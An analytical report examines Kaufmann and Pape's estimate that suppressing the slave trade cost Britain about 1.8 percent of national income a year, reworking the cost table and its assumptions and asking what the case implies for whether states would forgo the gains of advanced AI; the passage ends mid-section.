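# What Britain Gave Up to End the Slave Trade, and Whether States Would Give Up the Gains from Advanced AI

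## The British campaign and the argument drawn from it

Between 1807 and 1867 Britain used its navy, courts and diplomats to end the Atlantic slave trade. It stopped its own merchants first, then worked to stop those of other nations. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that the campaign cost Britain about 1.8 percent of its national income each year for sixty years. They knew of no state that had paid more for a moral aim abroad.

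Writers have since used the estimate to argue that moral conviction can override economic interest. A similar question now arises with artificial intelligence. Some scientists, politicians and public figures want governments to halt or slow work on the most advanced AI systems, and a government that agreed would give up income and military power it might otherwise have had. Nobody knows whether states would do this, but the British campaign is one of the few historical cases of large-scale restraint whose cost anyone has estimated.

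### The campaign, 1807–1867

Britain dominated the slave trade at the start of the nineteenth century, shortly before it began its campaign against it. By Kaufmann and Pape's figures, British ships carried 52 percent of the enslaved people transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–1806. Both shares were rising. West Indian sugar production alone equalled about 4 percent of Great Britain's national income. Sugar production depended on a constant supply of captives, because deaths on the sugar islands exceeded births. Jamaica imported 575,000 Africans during the eighteenth century but had an enslaved population of only 348,825 in 1807, according to *Britain, Slavery, and Anti-Slavery* (2021) by the Oxford theologian Nigel Biggar.

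Parliament banned the slave trade to recently captured colonies in 1806 and banned it for all British subjects in 1807. People already enslaved in the colonies stayed enslaved until the emancipation act of 1833. The act granted slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 5 percent of GDP at the time according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). It also bound the freed people to work for their old masters as unpaid "apprentices", an arrangement that ended in 1838.

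Other countries' slave traders were harder to stop. The United States banned slave imports in 1808 but did almost nothing until 1862 to keep slavers from sailing under its flag. International law protected merchant ships from search, so a captain could escape a British patrol by flying the flag of a country that had no search treaty with Britain. Between 1811 and 1850, slavers still carried an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic each decade.

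The Royal Navy kept a West Africa Squadron from 1819 to 1869 almost solely to suppress the slave trade. Biggar counts up to ten ships on the coast until 1833, seldom fewer than twenty between 1844 and 1865, and thirty-six at the peak. About 5,000 Britons died in the campaign, and disease caused most of the squadron's deaths. Over time Britain moved from treaties to coercion. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and in 1845 it did the same for Brazilian ships. In 1850 British warships pushed into Brazilian harbours and once exchanged fire with a fort. Brazil outlawed the trade that September and enforced the law. Cuba, the last large importer, stopped in 1867, also under British pressure.

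Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with eliminating about 80 percent of the trade. Naval patrols off Africa did much less of this than forcing the buyers to close their markets. According to Marginal Revolution's summary of work by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, the patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people but reduced the trade modestly at best, and the large fall came with Brazil's law. The two accounts mostly agree, because Kaufmann and Pape count the coercion of Brazil and Cuba as British effort.

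### What counts as costly international moral action

Kaufmann and Pape wanted to know when states pay heavily for moral aims abroad, and they picked the British campaign because it was the most extreme example they could find. They call such a policy a costly international moral action, and they set four conditions for it:

- The state explicitly justifies the policy on moral grounds.
- On balance, the policy harms the material interests of the state's own citizens, meaning their wealth, their lives or their national security.
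- Many or most citizens recognise that it has costs, even if they have only a vague idea of the size.
- Most important political groups bear some of the net cost, and the policy's strongest supporters especially.

The condition about supporters excludes cases in which a small group shifts the whole burden onto everyone else, which Kaufmann and Pape would call hijacking the state. Mixed motives are allowed as long as the citizens end up worse off. Untied development aid fits the definition because it brings the donor little business in return, but the American liberation of occupied countries in the Second World War does not, because the United States was also defending itself.

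By their account, Britain meets all four conditions. Taxpayers funded the squadron, consumers paid more for sugar, and exporters, shippers and bankers lost trade. The Protestant Dissenters at the core of the abolitionist movement came mainly from the urban middle class, which shared these losses. Some people foresaw the losses, including 769 Sheffield cutlers who stated in a 1789 petition against the slave trade that they expected to lose exports to Africa if it was abolished.

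Modern foreign aid is small by comparison. Rich countries gave an average of 0.23 percent of gross national product in untied aid between 1975 and 1996, and Norway, the most generous, gave about 0.81 percent. Kaufmann and Pape write that history offers "only one clearly qualified case" of costly international moral action. Untied aid fits the wording of their definition, so they must be treating it as too small to count. But the definition sets no threshold, and how rare the British case looks depends on where one sets it.

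### Later uses of the estimate

Biggar used the figure in January 2021 as evidence about national guilt and credit in the dispute over the British Empire's record. He presented the anti-slavery effort as a long imperial penance, and he compared the 1.8 percent with the 0.5 percent of GDP that Britain was then spending on aid and the slightly more than 2 percent it was spending on defence.

The philosopher William MacAskill put it to a more general use in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), and most of its present readers probably found it through that book. MacAskill helped to found effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited resources. His chapter on abolition takes up an old dispute about why slavery ended. In 1944 the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery once it was no longer profitable. Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977)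 showed that the slave economy was still thriving at abolition, and most historians now side with Drescher. MacAskill adds the cost of the suppression campaign as a further objection to Williams, because Britain would not have needed to spend so much to end the slave trade if it had already been dying out for economic reasons.

He writes that "enforcing abolition cost Britain almost 2 percent of its annual national income" and gives the period as 1807 to 1867. The book has the size and dates right, but some summaries of it say 2 percent of GDP for fifty years, which cuts a decade from the period. The word "enforcing" is more misleading, because it suggests that the state spent this money. Patrols, courts and diplomacy account for only 0.05 percentage points of Kaufmann and Pape's total, and most of the rest is income from trade that Britons never received.

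MacAskill concludes that changed moral attitudes were a major cause of the end of slavery, and that those attitudes might well not have changed. The historian Matthew Wyman-McCarthy, in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, points out that MacAskill wants people today to start considering the welfare of future generations, and treats the abolitionists as proof that a small group can widen a society's moral concern.

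Christopher Brown, the historian whose research MacAskill relies on most, agrees with much of this. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist career-advice organisation, he called the nineteenth-century changes very unlikely, given how profitable slavery still was. He also said that ideals alone would have failed and that abolition "needed to feel useful and beneficial to really important people". When the interviewer compared slavery with the oil industry, another lucrative business that people have moral reasons to give up, Brown called it "not a bad comparison".

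Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* is harsher. It objects that MacAskill credits moral change with results that came from revolution, war and buying off slave owners. The book cites the £20 million payment as evidence that abolition was expensive, but the payment is also evidence that conviction alone could not get the bill past the owners' opposition. Because Britain paid the owners to give way rather than simply overruling their interests, anyone who uses the British figure as a measure of moral force has to answer this objection.

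### What restraint on AI would mean

Proposals to restrain AI differ in how much a state would have to give up. Most concern superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental work.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists Prince Harry, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and the former US national security adviser Susan Rice among the signatories. The organisers do not want to stop AI in general. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute's director, Anthony Aguirre,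 accepts that many people want powerful AI tools for science, medicine and productivity, but criticises the race to build systems that replace people.

A pause would temporarily stop the most advanced work, under an agreement among the countries able to do that work. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt, a Labour peer and former minister, asks the British government to lead the way to a pause. He notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said he would advocate one if other companies and countries joined in. The distinction between a pause and a prohibition is not sharp, since the October statement also names the conditions for lifting its ban.

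The mildest proposals would slow development without stopping it. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for delaying superintelligence to 2040. Its researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can gain time to prepare for it, Axios reported in *First look* (2026). This delay would postpone the gains from superintelligence, while a prohibition would rule them out for as long as it lasted.

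The proposals also differ in how many states must take part. *Deconfusing pauses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that a long global moratorium requires international agreement and strict enforcement, possibly by force, while regulation and economic measures could slow development without worldwide consent. The act of 1807 resembles these narrower measures, since it bound only British subjects and Parliament could pass it alone. Ending other countries' slave trade was closer to a global moratorium, and it took sixty years and naval force, including the shelling of a Brazilian fort.

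### From Britain to AI

No author appears to have applied Kaufmann and Pape's estimate to AI, so the argument below is this report's own inference from the case. Advocates of restraint usually cite other precedents. Hunt cites the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, and *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, cites the regulation that made new nuclear power stations uneconomical in the United States. Commenters on *What does it take to ban a thing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, bring up Britain's ban on slavery, but they argue about how much individual politicians mattered and don't mention the cost.

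Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. For sixty years Britain gave up about 1.8 percent of its national income a year to suppress the slave trade.
2. This was a real loss. Without the campaign Britons would have been richer by about that much, and the campaign brought them no wealth or power to make up for it.
3. Britain accepted the loss for moral reasons and knew that it was paying.
4. Present-day states resemble nineteenth-century Britain closely enough to be capable of the same thing.
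5. Forgoing the gains from advanced AI would be a sacrifice of the same kind.
6. It would also be of a size that states have shown they can bear.
7. Therefore states are able to forgo the gains from advanced AI.

Each step in the argument is open to challenge. Whether the loss was real depends on what would have happened without the campaign, which nobody can observe. The moral explanation must also account for party politics, since the abolitionists never had a majority and won by bargaining with factions that had other aims. The steps about AI depend on forecasts.

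If the historical steps hold, one can read the case in two ways. Read as an existence proof, it shows that states can bear a large cost for a moral aim. This answers a common argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks. Obsolete's *Human level AI is not inevitable* says that perhaps the most common reply to anyone who questions building AGI is that it is coming regardless, because it is too useful not to build. If that reply assumes that states never turn down very large gains, a single counterexample refutes it, but doesn't show how likely states are to turn them down. Kaufmann and Pape say that states "almost never" do this sort of thing, and they suspect that people are hardly ever committed enough to accept high costs purely for the benefit of foreigners.

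On the ceiling reading, the same number supports the opposite conclusion. If the costliest known case came to only about 2 percent a year, a much larger sacrifice has no precedent. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, also on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI able to replace human labour would raise growth rates tenfold or more, so stopping it would prevent nearly all of that growth. If an economy growing at 2 percent a year could have grown at 20, restraint would cost it about 18 percent of national income in the first year, ten times what Britain paid. On much lower forecasts, the early cost would fall within the British range. This reading also has a weakness, since the largest sacrifice on record need not be the largest possible, especially when the record contains only one clear case.

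Both readings also assume that restraint on AI would be a moral sacrifice in Kaufmann and Pape's sense, which advocates of restraint often dispute. Hunt grants that the major military powers have a clear incentive to seek superintelligence, but he says that racing for it endangers the racers themselves, who could lose control of their own military systems. A government that believed him would be protecting its own citizens, and a policy that leaves them better off on balance is not a costly international moral action. States routinely pay for protection. Britain's defence budget, at just over 2 percent of GDP, already takes a larger share than the suppression campaign did. The 1.8 percent figure would then not be an upper limit for such a government, and the British example would add little to the case that it could act. The example is most relevant to a government that expects its own people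 to benefit on balance from advanced AI and has to decide whether to hold back for the sake of others.

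## How the figure of 1.8 percent is built

The estimate comes from one table, in which Kaufmann and Pape list eight ways the campaign made Britain poorer. They express each as a share of national income, the total that a country's residents earn in a year. The shares are yearly averages for 1808 to 1867. The version below adds a total and a column that sorts the lines by kind of cost.

| Source of loss | Percent of national income a year | Kind of cost |
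|---|---|---|
| Suppression effort (naval, legal and diplomatic) | 0.05 | State spending |
| Indemnity to planters at emancipation | 0.09 | State spending |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 | Revenue never received |
| Slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55 | Lost business |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17 | Lost business |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 | Lost business |
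| Sugar-carrying trade | 0.23 | Lost business |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 | Cost to consumers |
| **Total as printed** | **1.78** | |
| **Sum of the eight lines** | **1.95** | |

### What the lines cover

Only the suppression effort and the indemnity are outlays, meaning money the state paid. Together they come to 0.14 percent of national income a year, about a fourteenth of the table's total. Lost customs revenue is money the Treasury would otherwise have collected at the ports. Kaufmann and Pape don't say which duties they mean. Sugar duties are the most likely, since Britain taxed sugar heavily and the West Indies shipped less of it after abolition.

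Four lines are for lost business and add up to 1.49 percent, just over three quarters of the whole. The largest is the loss of the slave trade itself. After 1807 British merchants could no longer carry captives or supply those who did, and American, French and Spanish traders took over their markets. British manufacturers also lost sales in West Africa, where traders had exchanged their goods for people.

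The West Indian losses were less direct. The islands sold sugar and bought British goods, and at their peak, in 1803–1807, they accounted for 21 percent of Britain's overseas trade. Once planters could no longer import captives to replace the workers who died, output fell and costs rose. The islands then bought less from Britain, and British ships had less sugar to carry. British households also paid more for sugar.

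Kaufmann and Pape present the total as a cost to "British metropolitan society", meaning people in Britain itself and not those in the colonies. It therefore excludes the freed people's gains, although they too lived under British rule. It also excludes the profits that planters lost on sugar, even though most planters in the West India interest, the lobby for the slave colonies, lived in England as absentee landlords. The table's indemnity line records only what taxpayers paid these planters, not what the planters lost, so the estimate may be too low on this point.

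### A measure mostly of forgone gains

About 80 percent of the sum is income that Britons or their government never received. Britons did pay the extra money for sugar, but it too reflects an opportunity that Britain turned down, because Parliament kept out cheaper slave-grown sugar. The estimate therefore mainly measures forgone gains, the income a country would have had if it had not restrained itself.

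This is why the British case is compared with AI. A government that held back advanced AI would have to pay for inspectors and some means of checking that companies complied, but its main cost would be the output its economy never produced. If the 1.8 percent had been mostly naval spending, the natural comparison would have been with an enforcement budget. The figure for that comparison is 0.05 percent.

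The table's title refers to the costs of suppressing the slave trade, but its lines cover three policies: Britain's withdrawal from the trade in 1807, the emancipation of its own slaves in 1833, and the long effort to stop foreign traders. Only the 0.05 percent for ships, courts and diplomacy clearly belongs to the effort against foreigners. Nearly everything else follows from rules that Britain imposed on its own merchants, planters and consumers while its competitors carried on. Kaufmann and Pape note that because other countries did not follow, Britain cut only itself off from the economic benefits of slave labour. The figure therefore mostly measures the cost of Britain's holding back alone, and a much smaller part of it is the cost of making other countries do the same.

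Forgone gains are also harder to measure than payments. The Treasury recorded what it paid, but income that was never earned doesn't appear in any accounts. Each of the lost-business lines therefore needs a counterfactual, an assumption about how trade would have gone without abolition.

### The lines do not add up to the total

The eight lines sum to 1.95, but the printed total is 1.78. Rounding can account for at most 0.045 of that 0.17 gap, because the eight lines and the total could each be off by up to 0.005.

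The gap is exactly the size of the line for exports to West Africa. Many of those exports were supplies for slave traders, which the slave-trade line already includes, so counting both lines in full would count some sales twice. Kaufmann and Pape may have left the West African exports out of the total for this reason and kept the line in the table for information, but they do not say so.

The indemnity (0.09) and the lost customs revenue (0.08) also add up to the gap of 0.17. An economist might leave both out because they are transfers, which move money between people in the same country without reducing its total income. The indemnity took money from British taxpayers and gave much of it to owners living in Britain, and a duty that the Treasury fails to collect may stay with the person who would have paid it. But if Kaufmann and Pape had reasoned this way, it would be odd for them to list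 the two items as losses. The overlap in the African trade seems a more likely explanation, given the wording of the slave-trade line. Both explanations are guesses, and the gap could also be a simple addition error.

Kaufmann and Pape write "nearly 2 percent" in the introduction and "roughly 1.8 percent" elsewhere in the article. The second phrase matches the printed total, so a misprinted digit in the table is unlikely to explain the discrepancy, whereas a mistake in the addition would have carried over into the text. If 1.95 is right, the estimate rises by about a tenth. That is small compared with the uncertainty in the individual lines, and far smaller than the disagreement among forecasts of what AI will add to growth.

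Knowing the method would settle the matter, but it does not seem to be public. Under the table, Kaufmann and Pape give their own names and the year 1999 as the source, but the article's reference list has no such entry. They may have meant that the calculations were their own, or they may have forgotten to list a separate paper. The journal's page for the article shows no appendix or supplement, and the abstract there gives no percentage. No working paper with the method appears to be in circulation.

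Outsiders can check very little of this, because for most of the lines the article gives only a percentage, without the information needed to derive it. A reader can't tell, for example, whether the 0.55 percent for the slave trade measures the merchants' sales or only their profits, which would be much smaller. The article does give enough information to reconstruct the indemnity line almost exactly and the sugar line roughly.

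### The indemnity, worked through

To turn £20 million into a share of national income, one first needs the national income. Kaufmann and Pape do not state it in pounds, but they put the national debt at the time of emancipation at £800 million and add that this was about 225 percent of gross national product, a close equivalent of national income. The rest is arithmetic:

1. £800 million divided by 2.25 gives a national product of about £356 million.
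2. £20 million is 5.6 percent of £356 million.
3. 5.6 percent of one year's product, spread evenly over sixty years, is 0.094 percent a year, which rounds to the 0.09 in the table.

The result agrees with the printed line, so this is probably close to what they did. Tax Justice Network (2020), a campaign group that looked into the loan behind the indemnity, also uses the rounder figure of 5 percent of GDP. That figure would imply an economy of £400 million and a line of 0.08.

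People also often describe the indemnity as a share of government spending, which makes it sound much larger. HM Treasury (2018), in reply to a freedom of information request, confirmed that £20 million was about 40 percent of the government's total expenditure in 1833. Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan* (2020) gives that expenditure as £48.8 million. That was only about 14 percent of the national income implied by Kaufmann and Pape, so a payment equal to 40 percent of government spending was less than 6 percent of national income.

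On the same base, 1833 national income, the table's printed total of 1.78 percent would be about £6.3 million a year, roughly an eighth of government spending at the time. The suppression effort would be less than £180,000 a year. Both figures are averages for a growing economy, so they show only the scale.

Growth affects the indemnity line too. Dividing the indemnity's share of national income in 1833 by sixty assumes that the economy stayed the same size for sixty years. If national income averaged £450 million a year over the period, £20 million would be 0.07 percent of the total. The difference is trivial for this line, but the same choice arises for every cost concentrated in certain years, and it matters more when the cost is large.

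The 0.09 percent a year in the table is an average over sixty years, and taxpayers never paid the indemnity that way. According to Kaufmann and Pape, the plan was to pay it off by raising all taxes by 4 percent for ten years. Four percent of a revenue of about £50 million is £2 million a year, so ten years would cover the principal. That would have taken 0.56 percent of national income a year, six times the table's average, and nothing afterwards. Parliament was preoccupied with saving money and found the sum shocking. In the table, the loss of Britons' business with the West Indies is six times as large as the indemnity, but it never appeared in a budget.

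In the event, the government borrowed the money. Full Fact cites the historian Nicholas Draper, who found that a syndicate led by the bankers Nathan Rothschild and Moses Montefiore underwrote £15 million, and that the government paid the other £5 million directly in its own stock. The debt later passed into other government bonds, and the Treasury redeemed the last of these in 2015. The Treasury has no record of how much of the original loan was still outstanding by then. Bennett and Anson's *The Compensation Agency Business* shows from the Bank of England's ledgers that the £5 million in stock went to slave owners in Barbados, Mauritius, the Cape of Good Hope and the Virgin Islands. Some of the indemnity therefore probably left Britain, which weakens the case for treating all of it as a transfer within the country.

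The indemnity also may not belong in a table about the slave trade. It bought the freedom of people already in the colonies, more than 800,000 according to *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022), and came a generation after the ban on importing captives took effect. Kaufmann and Pape include it because they treat emancipation as part of the same moral effort. Removing it to count only the cost of ending the slave trade would hardly change the total.

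### The price of sugar

The sugar line is an example of a forgone gain. Between emancipation and 1846, Britain's duty on foreign sugar averaged 288 percent of its price, compared with 72 percent on sugar from its West Indian colonies, according to Absell (2025), in *The Price and Welfare Consequences of the British Sugar Act of 1846*. Almost nobody in Britain could buy foreign sugar at that rate, so merchants landed cheap sugar from Cuba and Brazil and shipped it on to continental Europe. Once apprenticeship ended, the West Indian supply fell by an average of 26 percent between 1838 and 1850. Sugar from India and Mauritius made up the shortfall, but the British price still rose to its highest in twenty years.

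Kaufmann and Pape estimate that this protection cost British consumers between £5 million and £5.5 million a year from 1835 to 1846. They count eleven years, for a total of £55 million to £60.5 million. If national income averaged £400 million a year, the cost spread over the full sixty years is between 0.23 and 0.25 percent of national income a year, and their printed figure is 0.24 percent.

The match is good, but Kaufmann and Pape also write that Britons paid more for tropical goods before 1835 and after 1846 than they would have if the West Indies had gone on importing captives. If the eleven years of protection already account for the whole amount on this line, it includes little or nothing for the other forty-nine years.

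Politicians at the time used a much lower figure for the cost of dearer sugar. Absell reports that when Parliament debated opening the market in 1846, opponents spoke of a sacrifice of £24 million. They were arguing that Britain should not waste what it had already given up, so they had no motive to make the amount look small. If their figure covers the same years, it would cut the sugar line to about 0.10 percent and the printed total to 1.64 percent. It is not clear how they arrived at it, while Kaufmann and Pape rely on later historians and a statistical work of 1843.

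Counting only the extra money people spent on sugar also leaves out the sugar that many households went without because of the policy. Absell used monthly prices and import volumes from 1840 to 1853 to estimate what happened when the duty on foreign sugar came down. He associates the cut with a rise in consumption of 31 to 43 percent over the level before the act.

Figures from the same debate allow a rough check on the customs line. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Charles Wood, expected duty on colonial sugar alone to bring in £3.46 million a year, and £4.4 million if Parliament let in foreign sugar as well. By his reckoning, the Treasury was giving up a little over £900,000 a year, though he was arguing for the change and had reason to be hopeful about the revenue. Eleven years of that loss, averaged over the sixty years on the same assumption about national income, comes to about 0.04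 percent a year, or half the customs line. The other half would have to come from other years or other goods.

### Costs outside the table

The table is in percentages of national income, so it leaves out deaths. About 5,000 British people died in the campaign, which Kaufmann and Pape reckon is equivalent to 55,000 deaths in a country the size of the United States in 1999. The West Africa Squadron lost the most people, but the count also includes deaths in the squadrons in the Caribbean and off South America, in the army garrisons at Sierra Leone and elsewhere on the coast, among officials of the court that tried captured slave ships, and on several expeditions inland. The government sent one of these expeditions up the Niger in 1841 to draw a slave-trading region into other commerce, and many of its members died, mostly from disease.

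Other writers give lower death tolls. Sullivan, in *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade*, counts more than 1,500 naval personnel who died of disease or in action, and The Spectator gives a figure of about 2,000 British lives. Sullivan counts only the navy, and the wider scope of Kaufmann and Pape's count probably explains much of the difference. Even their count averages only about 83 deaths a year. The campaign also damaged relations with France and the United States, at some risk to British security, and the table assigns no monetary value to that either.

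The most striking economic change that the table leaves out is the fall in the British colonies' share of the world's sugar production, from 55 percent in 1805 to 15 percent by 1850. Their output fell much less than their share. In the first thirty-five years after abolition, British West Indian production dropped by nearly 25 percent, while production in the competing slave economies rose by more than 210 percent.

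A simple calculation separates the two effects. Suppose the British colonies initially produce 55 units of sugar and everyone else, treated here as slave economies, produces 45. If British output falls by a quarter and the others' output doesn't change, the British share drops only to 48 percent. If British output holds steady and the others' grows by 210 percent, the share drops to 28 percent. Both changes together bring it to 23 percent, and the remaining fall to 15 percent came in the 1840s. Most of the lost share therefore reflects the growth of Britain's rivals, above all Cuba and Brazil, which went on importing captives. The West Indian lines in the table depend on an assumption about how much of that growth the British colonies would have captured if Parliament had let them keep importing captives too.

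## Whether the figure measures a real loss

Lost business counts fully as lost income only if the people and property in it could not be employed elsewhere. After 1807 a Liverpool merchant could no longer send his ship to Africa for captives, but he could send it to America for cotton. A Sheffield cutler who lost his African orders could look for other customers. Britain lost only the difference between what these people would have earned in the old trades and what they earned in the new ones.

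Economists make the same comparison when they define profit. In their study of the slave trade, Thomas and Bean (1974) use "economic profit" for the return above what a resource could have earned in its next best use. If a slave trader made 10 percent a year on his capital and could have made 8 percent in the timber trade, the ban would have ended his whole business but cost him only 2 percent of his capital a year.

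### How much depends on re-employment

A short formula shows how far the estimate depends on this. Let m be the share of the lost business that was a true loss of income. In Kaufmann and Pape's table, the suppression effort, the indemnity, the lost customs revenue and the higher price of sugar do not depend on m, and they come to 0.46 percent of national income a year. The slave trade, exports to the West Indies and the carrying of sugar come to 1.32 percent. Leaving out exports to West Africa makes the lines agree with the printed total, so:

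total = 0.46 + 1.32m

If all the lost business was lost income, m is 1 and the total is the printed 1.78 percent. If half of it was, the total is 1.12 percent, and if a tenth was, it is 0.59 percent.

These values of m are illustrations, because the true value can't be determined from the table. Kaufmann and Pape do not state their method. If they had already allowed for re-employment, m = 1 would be correct, but nothing in the article suggests that they did. They write that manufacturers, shippers, merchants and bankers "lost business" and don't mention what these people did afterwards.

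The share must also have changed over time. In 1808 some ships and warehouses probably stood empty. By the 1840s most of the missing trade had never existed, and the money that would have paid for its ships had gone into something else. If m started at 1 and fell evenly to zero over ten years, its average over the sixty years would be about 0.08, and the total would be 0.57 percent. For m to average a half, the resources that left these trades would have had to earn only half of what the old trades would have paid them for two generations.

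People in the trade expected much worse. James Penny, who was heavily involved in it, predicted that Liverpool would fall as fast as it had risen, according to *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution* (Heblich, Redding and Voth, 2023). But Liverpool kept growing after 1807, largely through trade in American cotton. Enslaved people grew nearly all of that cotton until the 1860s, so some of the business that replaced the slave trade still depended on slavery. That counts against Britain morally, but it also made the economic loss smaller.

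### Payments that stayed in the country

The indemnity and the lost customs revenue were largely transfers within Britain, so most of their 0.17 percent was not a loss to the country. The real loss from them was whatever went to owners abroad, plus any harm from the other taxes the government had to raise. Nobody has separated these amounts, but leaving out both items gives a lower limit on the country's total loss.

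| Share of lost business that was lost income (m) | Total with all costs in the formula | Total without indemnity and customs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.78 | 1.61 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.29 |

Part of the sugar line may also be a transfer, because some of the extra money households paid went to planters living in England. The rest covered the higher cost of growing sugar without slaves, which was a real loss. If half of the line were a transfer, every figure in the table above would fall by another 0.12.

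### Eltis on profits and suppression costs

The historian David Eltis found that Britain spent almost as much on suppressing the Atlantic slave trade between 1816 and 1862 as it had earned in profits from the trade over an equal period up to 1807, according to Biggar's summary. That seems to contradict Kaufmann and Pape, whose table puts the loss of the slave trade at 0.55 percent of national income, eleven times the 0.05 percent it gives for the suppression effort.

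The spending is not in dispute. Eltis put it at about £12 million between 1816 and 1865, according to a review of his book in The New York Review of Books. Spread over Kaufmann and Pape's sixty years, that is £200,000 a year, or 0.05 percent of national income if national income averaged £400 million. The table gives the same percentage.

The two comparisons count different things as the value of the trade. Eltis counts profits, which are what slave traders had left after paying for ships, crews and trade goods. If those profits were slightly higher than the later spending, they came to roughly £250,000 a year. The table's 0.55 percent of the same average national income is £2.2 million a year, almost nine times as much. That figure covers business that Britons would have done after 1807, including the goods that other firms sold to slave traders. Eltis deducts sailors' wages and payments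 to manufacturers as costs, but the table can include them in the lost business.

Growth in the trade is unlikely to explain a ninefold difference. Slave ships brought 771,000 people to the European colonies in the West Indies, the United States and Brazil in the 1790s, by Kaufmann and Pape's figures, and crossings averaged 525,000 a decade between 1811 and 1850. Eltis estimated that if Britain had left its own trade open, at least 250,000 more people would have crossed between 1811 and 1830. That would raise the average for those two decades to about 650,000 a decade, still below the 1790s figure. Rising slave prices in the Americas might have increased profits per voyage, but probably not by enough to explain the difference. The line therefore seems to measure something much broader than profit, such as sales.

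If the traders' profits had been the only lasting loss, the slave-trade line would fall from 0.55 to about 0.06 percent, and m would be about 0.1. This estimate may be too high, because the traders could have earned a normal profit in another business, or too low, because it assumes that every sailor and supplier found equally good work.

Other estimates of the profits vary widely. Heblich and colleagues give about 0.5 percent of GDP as the conventional figure. If that is right, the table's line could be all profit, and Eltis's comparison would be a weaker reason for choosing a low m. The historian David Richardson, whom Biggar cites, estimated that slave-trade profits contributed less than 1 percent of domestic investment around 1790. Investment was then about 6 percent of GDP, judging from other figures that Heblich and colleagues cite, so the profits that traders invested at home were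 less than 0.06 percent of GDP. Total profits would match the conventional figure only if traders spent nearly nine-tenths of them.

Despite his comparison, Eltis (1987) argues in *Economic Growth and the Ending of the Transatlantic Slave Trade* that abolition greatly hindered British economic expansion. He put most of the loss in the plantation economy, and there he went further than Kaufmann and Pape. Captives were in ample supply on the African coast and their price there stayed low, but planters in the Americas were short of labour. In his view, an open trade would probably have made cotton goods, coffee and sugar much cheaper to buy, and British exporters would have found larger markets in Africa, Brazil and the West Indies. He remarked that if national income had been the only concern, the navy would have done better to protect an illegal slave trade from Cuba to Texas.

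The table has no line for coffee or cotton, so Eltis's argument would raise the estimate. But he also gives a reason to lower it. British capital, credit, insurance and manufactured goods helped make the illegal foreign slave trade profitable, the New York Review reports. British manufacturers therefore kept selling some supplies to slave traders after British ships had left the trade. Unless Kaufmann and Pape subtracted these sales, they counted some business that Britain still had as lost.

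### Whether the plantations had a future

The West Indian lines in the table depend on a separate assumption, that the sugar colonies would have prospered if Parliament had let them import captives. The historian Eric Williams thought they were already failing. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), he argued that American independence began an irreversible decline in the British Caribbean, where planters faced exhausted soil, heavy debts and inefficient labour. According to Williams, only trade subsidies kept the planters going, and the subsidies led them to grow more sugar than the protected British market needed. He believed this overproduction brought about the end of the slave trade in 1807 and of slavery in 1833.

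If Williams was right, most of the West Indian loss in the table would have happened anyway, so it should not count as a cost of abolition. His argument would also weaken the moral explanation, because Parliament would have sacrificed little by closing a business that was already failing.

Seymour Drescher tested the decline thesis in *Econocide* (1977) with statistics on overseas trade, a measure Williams himself had relied on. He found that trade between Britain and the West Indies grew sharply in both directions from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The islands' share of British trade peaked in the early nineteenth century and began its long decline only well after the ban. Britain also had room to expand, with uncultivated land in Jamaica and in newly acquired Trinidad and Demerara, and a navy that could have given it close to a monopoly of the slave trade.

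The New York Review's reviewer accepted this result but thought Drescher had not explained why many people at the time believed the islands were in decline. The reviewer suggested that they were thinking of older colonies such as Barbados. Drescher might also have distinguished more clearly between profitability and the structural weaknesses of the slave colonies, since a colony can export more each year and still have poor soil and indebted owners.

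The colonies' history after 1807 fits Drescher's account better than Williams's. According to figures in The New York Review of Books, the enslaved population fell by about 11 percent in Jamaica and about 25 percent in the new sugar colonies between 1807 and emancipation, so planters ran short of labour as demand for sugar was rising. Even so, the British colonies exported more sugar than Cuba and Brazil together until 1834. This suggests that much of the West Indian loss came after emancipation, and that less of it came between 1808 and 1834 than a yearly average implies.

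Drescher showed that the sugar trade was growing, but this does not imply a high value of m, because British capital might have earned nearly as much elsewhere. A growing industry can close with little loss of income if its workers and investors have good alternatives. His evidence supports the table's figure for lost business but does little to show how much of that business was lost income.

Some historians doubt that the plantations made Britain any richer, even when they were growing. Heblich and colleagues cite Thomas and Bean, who calculated that Britain did not profit from the plantations, and Lowell Ragatz, who argued in 1928 that West Indian planters barely covered their costs. Drescher disputed these claims. On the most pessimistic view of the plantations, Britain would have lost little from abolition beyond what it spent on enforcement and the disruption of ending the trade.

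### Sugar's share of the economy

Williams also made an earlier and larger claim, that profits from slavery before 1807 paid for much of the Industrial Revolution. A country that gave up such a source of industrial growth would have lost more than the table shows.

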